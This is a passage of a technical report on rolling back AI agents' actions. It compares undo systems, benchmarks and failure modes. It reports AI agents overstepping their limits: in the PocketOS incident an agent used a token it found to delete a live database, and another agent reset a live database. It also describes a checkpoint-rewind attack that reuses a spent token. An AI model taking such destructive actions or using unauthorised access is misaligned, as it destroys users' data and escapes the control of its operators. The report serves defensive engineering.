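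A person or program still has to identify the bad transaction. ODAM relies on an intrusion detection program for this, but such a program may well miss an agent's mistaken update, which comes from an authorized account and looks like routine work. Once a person has identified the update, the repair needs nothing from the agent, neither an undo step nor a description of what it did.

### Rewind, repair, replay

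Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, took a different approach with an email server. They wanted to help human operators recover from their own mistakes, such as a badly configured spam filter that loses legitimate mail. Their system has three steps:

1. **Rewind:** The system restores everything on the server, including the operating system, to a time before the mistake.
2. **Repair:** The operator fixes the cause, for example by correcting the filter.
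3. **Replay:** The system runs the users' later requests again on the repaired server.

The first step, rewinding, restores a copy of the disk, so it works even if the software corrupted the data in ways that nobody understands. The last step, replay, uses a log of requests, such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one", because copying the later disk contents forward would overwrite the repair. A separate program between the users and the server records each request before the server handles it, so the log can include mail that a misconfigured server turned away.

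This procedure meets the criterion for a sound compensation without anyone having to write an undo. It restores the original state and carries out only the later work. But people may have already seen the results of the mistake.

Brown and Patterson dealt with this by keeping a record of what each user had seen, usually as a short digital fingerprint. After replay, the system compares the new results with the old. It ignores messages that appear only after replay, since replay is meant to recover lost mail. If a message that a user had already seen has changed or disappeared, the system leaves an apology and an explanation in that user's mailbox. If a user had saved a message to a folder that no longer exists, the system re-creates the folder inside one named "Lost&Found".

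A user may also have acted on what they saw, for instance by deleting a message after reading it. If the repair changes the message's content, the user might no longer want to delete it. The system can't determine this, so it cancels the deletion and notifies the user, who can delete the message again.

The same caution applies to senders. If the server rejected a message by mistake and the sender has already received the final rejection notice, the system won't deliver the message during replay, because the sender may have found another way to reach the recipient. To leave time for a repair, the server delays the final notice, typically by four hours, and meanwhile sends a temporary notice that delivery has failed but will be retried.

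Brown and Patterson tested the system with 10,000 simulated users. Rewinding half an hour of peak traffic took almost ten minutes, mainly because their storage equipment lacked a suitable way to move between copies. The equipment's built-in restore took eight seconds but destroyed all later copies. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so replaying the same half hour would take around 23 minutes. A 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of requests. In a follow-up study with human participants, Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) found that the tool made the email service more dependable but that some behavior needed improvement.

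A company could protect its customer table this way, but only if it had logged corrections in a form that fits both the old and new versions of the table. Restoring the old table and replaying the 150 corrections would then give the right result for every name. But a request such as "set the last name to Ruiz Gil" can't be replayed on the old table, which has no last-name column. Brown and Patterson had a similar problem with email, where a message's number changes whenever someone adds or removes another message. They gave each message a permanent identifier and used it in the log of requests. The company would have to log "customer 512 gives his name as Juan Carlos Ruiz Gil".

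Engineers therefore have to design the replay for each application. The email version needed 13 types of request and about two months of one person's work. But they do this work before any mistake occurs, and the server uses the same code to handle everyday requests, so normal use is likely to reveal bugs. Normal use doesn't test an undo that an agent writes for a single change.

Brown and Patterson's system covered only the mail that the server received and stored. They did not try to recall messages that users had sent to other people.

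## How do agent systems get their undo steps, and how well do they work?

Brown and Patterson designed their undo by hand for a single email server. An agent may use dozens of tools in an order that nobody planned, so few companies could put that much work into every job it does. Designers of agent systems have looked for ways to get undo steps with less work. The table lists their systems roughly by how much a model writes, from most to least.

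| System | Where each undo step comes from | What determines which steps to undo |
|---|---|---|
| GoEx (2024) | A model writes it, unless a developer has supplied one | The user's request |
| SagaLLM (2025) | A model writes it as part of the workflow | A list that the workflow keeps as it runs |
| RAC (May 2026) | A developer or a model names a tool that reverses the action | A log of tool calls |
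| STRATUS (2025) | A program restores a recorded earlier state | A stack of recorded actions |
| AgentRewind (August 2026) | A program restores saved files | The agent's choice of an earlier point |

### A model writes the undo and its test

Patil and colleagues based GoEx on the idea that people can judge a result more easily than the code that produces it. The user lets the agent act, looks at what happened, and keeps or reverts the change. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, though they accept that the process may matter more for something like an audit report. The approach needs a reliable undo because the user sees the change only after it has happened.

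When the agent calls an outside service such as Slack, GoEx searches a table of known undo calls. If it finds none, a model writes one, and GoEx records whether that call worked. The aim is for the model "to be wrong at most once". But one success is weak evidence, because after a single trial on "John Smith", the table would list the faulty join as a working undo. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to the actions listed there.

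For databases, GoEx offers the user two options. With "versioning", GoEx keeps the transaction open until the user commits or cancels it, so the database supplies the undo. With "reversal", the change takes effect at once, and a model writes the undo from the original command and the table's structure. Reversal lets other people keep using the table, but the undo may have unexpected effects.

GoEx can test a reversal by running the action and then the undo on a small made-up database. A model generates this database with the same structure as the real one, which would take a lot of resources to copy. The structure doesn't specify how many words the customers' names have, so the test covers only the kinds of names that the model includes.

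The test for files is better because GoEx copies the real folder, including any unusual files that a model wouldn't have invented. However, a model also writes the comparison, which may check only the file names. The user can avoid model-written undos by having GoEx save versions of the folder with Git. Git doesn't track anything outside that folder, so GoEx confines the agent to it.

Patil and colleagues published no measurements of how often the model-written undos worked.

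### A model writes the compensations into the workflow

SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, prepares its compensations before anything runs. As Perera and colleagues describe it, a model turns the user's request into a plan and revises the plan until it meets the requirements. After a person approves the plan, a model converts it into a program that pairs every operation with a compensation. If a step fails, the program runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, as in any saga.

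The person approves the plan before the model writes the program, so the approval doesn't necessarily cover the compensations. The model also chooses each compensation's inputs, such as which booking to cancel. Because SagaLLM plans in advance, it may have to undo its work, write a new plan and start again after a failure the plan didn't allow for.

### A log determines what to undo

RAC leaves less to the model. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car for one trip, and the car booking fails.

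1. RAC logs every tool call before it runs and adds the result afterwards. The log now contains a completed flight booking, a completed hotel booking and a failed car booking.
2. If the error looks temporary, RAC waits and tries the car booking again.
3. If that doesn't work, a model looks for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If that fails too, RAC works back through the log and compensates for the hotel and then the flight.
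5. RAC adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context. An agent that was about to charge a fee for changing a trip, for example, can then see that the change failed.

RAC takes the list of bookings from the log rather than from the agent, so an agent that loses track of its bookings during a long task can't leave one out of the rollback.

RAC also needs a way to undo each call. It looks for a tool that reverses the original one, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". The agent's developer can list such pairs. The tool's developer can also name the reversing tool in the original tool's description. Agents get this description through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for discovering tools, so every agent that uses the tool can find its reverse. If neither developer has named a reversing tool, RAC uses a model to identify one. It may also use a model to work out where to find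 the reversing tool's inputs, such as the confirmation number that the airline returned.

These sources are not equally trustworthy. The developer of a booking tool probably knows whether canceling returns the full fare, but a model has to infer this from the tools' names and descriptions, as the acting agent would.

RAC rolls back everything in the log, so it can't keep the flight and undo only the hotel. If a compensation fails, RAC's published procedure stops there and reports the error. A failed hotel cancellation would therefore leave the customer with both the hotel and the flight.

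### When RAC finds no compensation

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues reason that a command that prints text has no opposite, and that stopping with an error whenever an agent used such a command would block a lot of harmless work.

The assumption is dangerous because irreversible actions have no compensation either. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, RAC treats an R4 action, which nobody can undo, like an R0 action, which changes nothing. If the customer job failed after the emails had gone out, RAC could reverse the table changes and skip the emails. The rollback would finish without an error, and nothing would prompt the company to write to the 2,000 customers again. The same happens if a compensation exists but the model overlooks it.

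A safer rule would treat an unknown tool as irreversible and require a person's approval before the agent uses it. This would bring back some of the interruptions that RAC avoids, but a developer could mark the print command as harmless once, just as developers now register compensations. Perera and colleagues suggest letting users configure what happens, or asking a model whether a tool has side effects, and leave both to future work. Asking a model would be risky because it could wrongly classify an irreversible action as having no side effects.

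### Tests with injected failures

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an ordinary agent built in LangGraph, a framework for writing agents. They also tested the ordinary agent with extra instructions and examples for recovering from failures. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a model supplied RAC's compensations.

Even the ordinary agent succeeded in every run on five planning tasks whose descriptions listed the possible failures. Perera and colleagues then wrote three tasks with failures that the descriptions didn't mention. In two of these, an agent schedules jobs on machines that break down, either temporarily or for good. In the third, it books flights for three people one at a time. The last booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the other two. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three.

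| Task | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdowns | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Group booking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The group booking is the best test of rollback here because it requires the agent to reverse two actions that had succeeded. RAC did best, but it failed once. The results list 15 compensations for RAC on this task, although each run needed only two.

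When Perera and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC and the other systems failed the group booking in all three runs. They blame hallucinations for the cases where the stronger model did worse, but three runs per model are too few to show that it was worse at this task. If the choice of model made no difference, RAC's two successes in six runs would both fall under the same model 40% of the time. GPT-5.4 did better on the permanent breakdowns, which the ordinary agent handled in all three runs without RAC's help.

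SagaLLM did worst when Perera and colleagues ran the permanent-breakdown task an extra time without limits on planning and text. It went through ten rounds of replanning, used five million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and carried out 34,000 needless compensations before it gave up. In a real factory or travel agency, each compensation would change a live system again, and some would cost money.

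This result may be weak evidence about SagaLLM's original design. Perera and colleagues couldn't get the published code to run, and Chang and Geng didn't answer their message, so Perera's team filled in part of the design, rewrote prompts and fixed errors in the generated code. The runaway loop could come from the original design or from the reconstruction.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC with human-specified compensations on some tasks but not on the group booking, so their tests don't show whether such compensations would have prevented the failures. They also report inconsistent results for one planning task, with RAC succeeding in all three runs in one table but in only one of three in another.

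SagaLLM and RAC both scored at least 97% on a customer-service benchmark, but the score counts handing the customer to a human as a success. On the telecom tasks, SagaLLM scored 100% but completed only 2% of them, while RAC completed 99%. A system that hands over the task before changing anything has nothing to undo, so a high score is not necessarily evidence of good rollback.

More importantly for agents that misunderstand their task, RAC mostly relies on errors to start a rollback, and the tests covered failures that produce an error. In the customer example, every command succeeds, so no error would start a rollback. RAC can also have a model look for problems that the user describes in a prompt, but here the user would have to anticipate names with three words.

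### A stack of earlier states

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs failures in cloud services without a human operator. Its detection and diagnosis agents can only read the services' state. A mitigation agent tries to fix the problem, and an undo agent reverses the attempt if it makes things worse.

The undo agent doesn't need a model to write its steps, because STRATUS records the current state of each thing before the mitigation agent changes it. STRATUS puts these records on a stack. To undo an attempt, the undo agent takes them off, latest first, and restores each state. This suits Kubernetes, a common platform for running cloud services, because operators describe the state they want and the platform works towards it. Restoring an earlier state mostly means submitting the earlier description again.

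STRATUS rejects commands that have no undo, which is the opposite of RAC's rule. It can also replace a destructive command with a reversible one, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

#### The commit rule

To decide whether to keep an attempted fix, STRATUS calculates the severity μ of the system's state s:

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

|A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service promises, such as a guaranteed response time, and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts. A complete outage has infinite severity.

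The mitigation agent works in transactions of up to 20 commands. STRATUS records the state before each transaction (s_pre) and checks the state after it (s_post). If the system is still running and μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre), the transaction commits. Otherwise, the undo agent restores s_pre.

Chen and colleagues prove that the severity visible between transactions never rises above b, its value when STRATUS detected the failure. The proof is by induction. At the start, the severity is b. Now take any later visible state s with μ(s) ≤ b. One of three things happens next:

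- An agent only reads the system. The state is still s, so its severity is still at most b.
- A transaction commits. By the commit rule, μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s), which is at most b.
- A transaction fails, and the undo agent restores s. The severity is again μ(s), so it is at most b.

In one example, STRATUS's mitigation agent installs a faulty version of a program, and the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30. STRATUS undoes the attempt, and the severity returns to 15.

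#### What the proof assumes

The last case of the proof works only if the undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues assume that it does, and call this assumption "faithful undo". The proof therefore doesn't show that any particular rollback is correct.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is hard to achieve because of external interactions and data inside applications. For example, if a faulty program deletes customer records while it is running, restoring the description of the old program replaces the software but doesn't bring back the records. They also concede that the rules for blocking destructive commands may miss some.

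In the proof, "visible" means visible to STRATUS's other agents, so customers can still experience the severity of 30 while a transaction is running. The proof also assumes the system doesn't change while an agent reads it, but in a real data center another machine may fail in the meantime.

Severity also doesn't cover every kind of damage. If STRATUS managed the customer table, splitting the names would probably raise no alert, break no service promise and leave every machine healthy. Severity would stay the same, so STRATUS would commit the change.

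Some designers use the model's own confidence to help decide what to commit. In *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026), an agent for data analysis first explores the data and then writes code. The system compares the model's confidence in that code with and without the evidence from the exploration. If the evidence makes little difference, the system may discard the attempt and retry, because the code might be based on a guess. This could catch an agent that never looked at the names. But if the agent had looked at twenty rows and found only two-word names, the evidence would support its mistake.

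#### How much undo helped

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for agents that manage cloud services, using GPT-4o. They also ran it without its undo and without any retries:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS with undo and retries | 69.2% (9 of 13) | 812 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% (3 of 13) | 1,222 seconds |
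| One attempt only | 15.4% (2 of 13) | 73 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. Chen and colleagues explain that a failed repair leaves the system in a worse state, which makes the next repair harder. But undo doesn't make up for a weaker model. With GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, the full system solved only three of the 13 problems.

On ITBench, another benchmark, STRATUS solved 50% of 18 problems with GPT-4o, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight problems it benefited because restarting the affected program made the simulated fault disappear. Real faults, such as a wrong setting, would often survive a restart.

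Both benchmarks measure whether the agent repaired the service, not how closely the undo restored the earlier state. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that undo is useful than that the proof's assumption holds.

### Snapshots of the workspace

*AgentRewind* takes a snapshot of the files in the agent's workspace around every call to a model or tool, so nobody has to write an undo step for each tool. When the agent decides it is stuck, it asks for a list of earlier points, chooses one and writes a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores the files and the agent's context to that point and adds the note.

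One test shows why saved files can be better than an undo the agent writes. An agent using GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library for astronomical images and catalog a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It ran the catalog program with the wrong setting and overwrote all six with valid images.

Without AgentRewind, the agent tried to repair the damage by making new malformed files. The library correctly rejected them, but their contents didn't match the originals. A check that tested only whether the library rejected the files would have passed this undo. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake but went back to the point just before it. This restored the original files and kept the earlier repairs to the library, and the agent then completed the task.

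On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8% of the time with AgentRewind and 62.2% without it. Resetting all the files after each failure and starting again with notes on earlier attempts gave 78.0%. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 51.2% of the time with AgentRewind and 43.1% with restarting, a smaller advantage that could be due to chance.

When the researchers rewound only the agent's context and left the files as they were, GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding, probably because the agent was then mistaken about the state of its files. Leaving out the note also reduced the success rate, to 51.2%, perhaps because agents repeated their mistakes.

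Whenever one of these agents submitted its work, the benchmark returned a message identifying the requirement it had failed to meet. An agent in real use may not get such a message, and without one it may never recognize that it should rewind.

AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the workspace, and its snapshots skip files inside the workspace that hold passwords or access keys. If the agent overwrites one of those files, rewinding won't restore it.

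Restoring the old state is also not enough if the agent then does the same thing again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They estimate that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. An AI model made these judgments, and it rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 96 runs it labeled. Most of the runs also involved answering questions, not changing systems. Still, the result fits the drop in AgentRewind's success rate without its notes.

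### Can a model undo only its own changes?

Rewinding a workspace, like reloading a backup, also erases any edits colleagues have made since the snapshot. To keep those edits, the agent would have to remove only its own changes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on tests before the model's release, includes tests of this ability in long coding sessions where a simulated user's changes are mixed with the agent's. The agent has to revert only its own changes. The card also reports a separate test of how well models avoid destructive actions in general. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the maximum.

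| Model | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved | Destructive actions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

OpenAI trained its agents for this task, and GPT-5.5 did far better than the earlier models, but it achieved a perfect reversion only about half the time. The card doesn't give the number of tests or define the scores exactly, but a perfect reversion presumably has to preserve the user's work. If so, GPT-5.4 Thinking often preserved the user's changes but failed to remove all of its own, while GPT-5.5 rarely had that problem and most of its failures involved damage to the user's work.

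GPT-5.3-Codex was better than GPT-5.2-Codex at avoiding destructive actions in general but worse at reverting its own changes, so these are evidently different skills. OpenAI describes the reversion tests as challenging, so everyday reversions may go better. But users most need help with the challenging cases, because after a long session it is hard to tell by eye which changes the agent made.

Developers can make undoing an agent's work easier by giving the agent its own copy of the files. Until someone merges that copy with the original, they can undo the work by discarding the copy, and no model has to work out who made which changes. After a merge, undoing the agent's work again requires separating its changes from everyone else's.

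Later results are harder to compare. The section on destructive actions in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often models avoid overwriting a user's changes, but not how well they revert their own. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. When the models also had to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44. OpenAI says its earlier evaluations used extra prompts urging caution, which it dropped for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5's reversion score may therefore be partly due to such prompts as well as to training.

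OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. Users should therefore need rollbacks less often, but this doesn't show that the model is better at carrying them out.

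## In what ways do rollbacks fail?

In OpenAI's tests, when coding agents tried to revert their work, some seem to have left part of it behind and some seem to have damaged the user's changes. Rollbacks can fail in other ways too, and the table shows how each failure could happen to the customer table.

| Failure | With the customer table |
|---|---|
| Wrong target | The undo steps run on a different table that also has first-name and last-name columns |
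| Partial restoration | The old names return, but not the column order that an import program relies on |
| Loss of later work | Reloading a backup wipes out the 150 corrections |
| Missing saved state | Nobody kept a copy of the middle names |
| Repeated external effects | The agent starts again from an earlier point and emails the same 2,000 customers |
| Worsened failure | After a crash halfway through the split, the join writes blanks over 40,000 intact names |

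A rollback can fail in several of these ways at once. The cases below show how each failure happens but not how common it is, because people mostly report dramatic failures.

### Wrong target

An undo step may change the wrong thing if it identifies its target by position or description, such as "the latest version" or "everyone in the toy department", because those can refer to something else by the time anyone runs the step.

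Waghmare and Sufi produced this failure in Git. An agent saved a new version of a project, which Git calls a commit, and a colleague then added another. The command for undoing the last commit removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work wasn't lost, but someone now had to repair the history as well as the agent's mistake.

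An undo step can avoid this by using the permanent identifier that Git gives every commit. Waghmare and Sufi tried a guard that blocked the undo if the latest commit was no longer the agent's. This protected the colleague's commit but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix.

The target can also be too broad. *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a bug report from a user of the code editor Cursor, describes two agents working on different documents. When the user undid one agent's changes, Cursor undid the changes of every active agent. Undoing everything since a checkpoint can be the same as undoing one agent's changes only while no other agent is working.

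### Partial restoration

A rollback may restore what people look at and miss something less visible. While a merge of two lines of work is pending, Git keeps a few small marker files until someone commits the result. If an agent makes that commit and then undoes it with the documented command, the project files and the branch return to their earlier state, but the markers don't. This happened in both of Waghmare and Sufi's trials. Everything looks ready to commit again, but Git will now record an ordinary commit instead of a merge, and may later try to merge the same changes a second time. Waghmare and Sufi had rated commits as R1, exactly restorable, in their draft list, and found this exception when they tested it.

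Whether a rollback works can also depend on software that the plan doesn't cover. In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi entered drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox brought back unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari returned an empty box. All three lost unsaved text from an editor with formatting. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the choice of browser may not explain the whole difference. Still, if an agent lists "reopen the tab" as the undo for "close the tab", that step could work on one computer and fail on another.

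The undo functions in some coding tools don't fully track all the ways an agent can change files. Anthropic warns that the rewind function in Claude Code, its coding agent, restores files the agent edited directly but not those it changed by running Bash commands. A reply to the Cursor forum report *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* confirms that Cursor's revert function doesn't fully cover changes by sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts.

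Another, more misleading Cursor bug makes the chat look reverted while the files stay modified, according to a reply in *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*. The user then has good reason to think the old files are back. The AgentRewind experiments suggest that such a mismatch harms agents too.

### Loss of later work

Waghmare and Sufi also compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file:

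- **Whole snapshot:** Restore the file as it was before the edit.
- **Guarded snapshot:** Restore it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did.
- **Three-way merge:** Compare the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. This separates the agent's changes from everyone else's, so the program can remove only the agent's. It stops if the two overlap.

Each result in the table comes from four trials, which all had the same outcome.

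| Colleague's later edit | Whole snapshot | Guarded snapshot | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| In another paragraph | Erased the colleague's edit | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erased the colleague's edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

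In the other 12 of the 48 trials, the system couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it withheld the agent's edit.

Restoring the whole snapshot erased later work whenever there was any. The merge did best, but it compares text without regard to meaning. If a colleague's new paragraph cites a sales figure that the agent added elsewhere, the merge will remove the figure but keep the paragraph that cites it.

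In a similar failure in SQLite, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with that row. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a program that compared only the starting and final states would report a perfect rollback.

For a changed value in an existing row, Waghmare and Sufi used a conditional undo, which restored the old value only if the row still held what the agent had written. This worked when other people had edited other rows, and it changed nothing when someone had edited the same row. Because the check and the change are one database command, nobody can edit the row between them. A program that checks a file and then restores it may leave time for someone to edit the file in between. The experiments didn't test for this because all the edits happened one after another.

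These experiments are small and artificial. The four trials behind each file result used nearly the same text, with different characters and line endings. The Git and SQLite experiments covered 16 scenarios with two texts each. Repeating these trials gave identical results, which adds little evidence because the same commands ran on the same data. Waghmare and Sufi also picked the scenarios to test particular claims about recovery. The results show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

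Some everyday tools lose later work in this way. According to the documentation for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, if a user edits a file by hand after Kiro takes a snapshot of it, reverting to that checkpoint loses the edits.

### Missing saved state

#### PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a statement that the web hosting company ETC Maryland republished.

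The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request, which deleted the live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Agents can make up such explanations, but this one fits the task it was doing.

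Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars they had booked, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane helped the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some new subscribers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

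Railway recovered the data, although early coverage, such as a report by ACS, Australia's professional society for computing, quoted Crane as saying that three months of reservations were gone. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes an April 27 message from Crane saying that Railway's chief executive had just shared the news of the recovery. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that PocketOS was running again "with all their data". By both companies' accounts, the deletion caused about three days of disruption but no permanent loss.

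Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The deletion made PocketOS's regular backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, which suggests that they still existed. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used. Either way, PocketOS depended on a copy that it couldn't find or restore by itself.

#### Other Railway customers

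Other customers couldn't count on such a recovery. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked Railway to recover a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deleting a volume this way was immediate and permanent.

In May, docrocket-mad asked in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* for the same help that PocketOS had received. This time a database command had deleted the tables but left the volume intact. According to the accepted answer, Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume but not valid commands inside a database. The customer had to try to reconstruct the data from the database's write-ahead log.

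After the PocketOS incident, Abdelwahab announced that Railway would delay all deletions by 48 hours so that customers could cancel them. But in June, whoszsubham reported deleting a live project from the command line while clearing out empty ones (*Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, 2026). Railway replied that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made in its web dashboard. The reply may have been out of date, or the new policy may have had a gap. Either way, a rollback plan that relied on the announcement might have failed.

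#### A live database mistaken for a test one

A similar accident followed in July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells the Reddit account of a developer who had let Claude Opus 5 work directly on a website's live database. The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. To do this, Prisma empties a disposable "shadow" database and rebuilds it from a folder of past structural changes, but the agent gave it the address of the live database.

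Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the out-of-date folder didn't include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. The developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources. The damage was limited because the site was a personal project. The only source for this account is one person's post.

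Both agents seem to have mistaken live data for test data. A rollback plan written by either one beforehand would probably have been useless, because an agent that thinks a database is disposable has no reason to back it up.

#### Backups that the agent can't delete

A company can protect itself by making backups on a fixed schedule, so the agent doesn't have to decide what to save. It should also keep them where the agent can't delete them. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommends logical dumps for this case. A logical dump is an export of the database's contents that the company can store elsewhere, preferably under a different account.

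The agent must not be able to delete the backups with any credentials it can find, including ones that nobody meant it to use. Crane created the PocketOS token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab points out that Railway offers tokens with narrower access, but concedes that Railway's setup process made it easy to create an overly powerful one.

The backup also has to be recent. PocketOS had an older copy that survived the deletion, but it was missing three months of bookings.

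### Repeated external effects

An agent that has gone back to an earlier point may repeat an action because its context no longer shows that it has already acted. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give an example:

1. An agent sends $500 to Bob and makes up a unique reference number for the payment.
2. The agent asks Bob's computer system to confirm receipt. The system returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
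3. The software that runs the agent restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment.
4. The agent sends $500 again, with a new reference number.
5. The bank doesn't recognize the number, so it treats the request as a new payment. Bob now has $1,000.

Banks and other services use such numbers to detect duplicates. This works for an ordinary program that stores the number and resends it after a crash. But a language model rewrites the request from scratch, and Zheng and colleagues note that its output can vary even with settings meant to make it repeatable. Bob could also exploit this by causing the crash on purpose, perhaps several times.

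Zheng and colleagues tested the scenario with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. The bank's duplicate check gave no protection in this setup. Zheng and colleagues placed the checkpoint immediately before the payment, so the results don't measure how often restored agents pay twice in real use.

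Rolling back an agent can also restore a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the agent receives a token that is valid for one deletion. After the agent deletes the data, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to just before the deletion. The agent has the token again, and the employee tells it to delete Bob's data. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, this attack worked both times when the server checked only that the token was genuine. It failed when the server kept a list of used tokens, because rewinding the agent didn't change that list.

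The list must also survive a rollback. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for Vault, a program that stores passwords and access tokens, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot.

Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent systems and found user reports of repeated actions in every one, including emails that CrewAI sent again and repeated charges in n8n. Some of these bugs don't involve rollback. In Claude Code, for example, an action sometimes ran again after the user approved it.

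#### Preventing repeated actions

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second model compares each new request with the log. If the request differs only in details such as the reference number, the system returns the old result without acting again. If the recipient is different, the system blocks the request until someone confirms the new course. The system also warns the agent before it reuses a spent token.

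They haven't built this defense, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be tricked. One difficult case is a customer who really owes Bob two payments of $500. The second request would look like a repeat, so the system might return the old receipt and never pay Bob the second $500.

For payments like these, a simpler method may work better. An ordinary program, rather than the model, could derive the reference number from the invoice. If a restored agent tried to pay the same invoice again, it would send the same number, and the bank would reject the duplicate. Two separate invoices would have different numbers, so both payments would go through. But this method needs a stable identifier for each action, which many agent tasks lack.

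*Resume Means Resume* (2026) formally defines how agents should resume from checkpoints, tests five agent frameworks against that definition, and provides a fix for the software layer that saves and restores checkpoints. It also describes Crab, a system that gives a restored agent saved responses so that the agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

### Rollbacks that make the failure worse

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital made a series of unwanted trades that cost it more than $460 million. Its staff tried to roll back a software change, but this spread the fault to more servers. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

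Knight had been installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to stock markets, but a technician missed one of them. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker on incoming orders that had once switched Power Peg on. When marked orders arrived, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

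Power Peg originally stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted those shares and didn't retest Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders without a limit.

While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too. If the incoming orders were spread evenly, this exposed eight times as many of them to the fault. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades. The SEC's order doesn't separate the losses before the removal from those after it.

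The rollback returned the seven servers to their earlier software, so a test that checked only for that would have passed. But the incoming orders had changed, and the earlier software wasn't safe with the new ones. The staff also seem to have blamed the new code, when the trouble came from its absence on one server.

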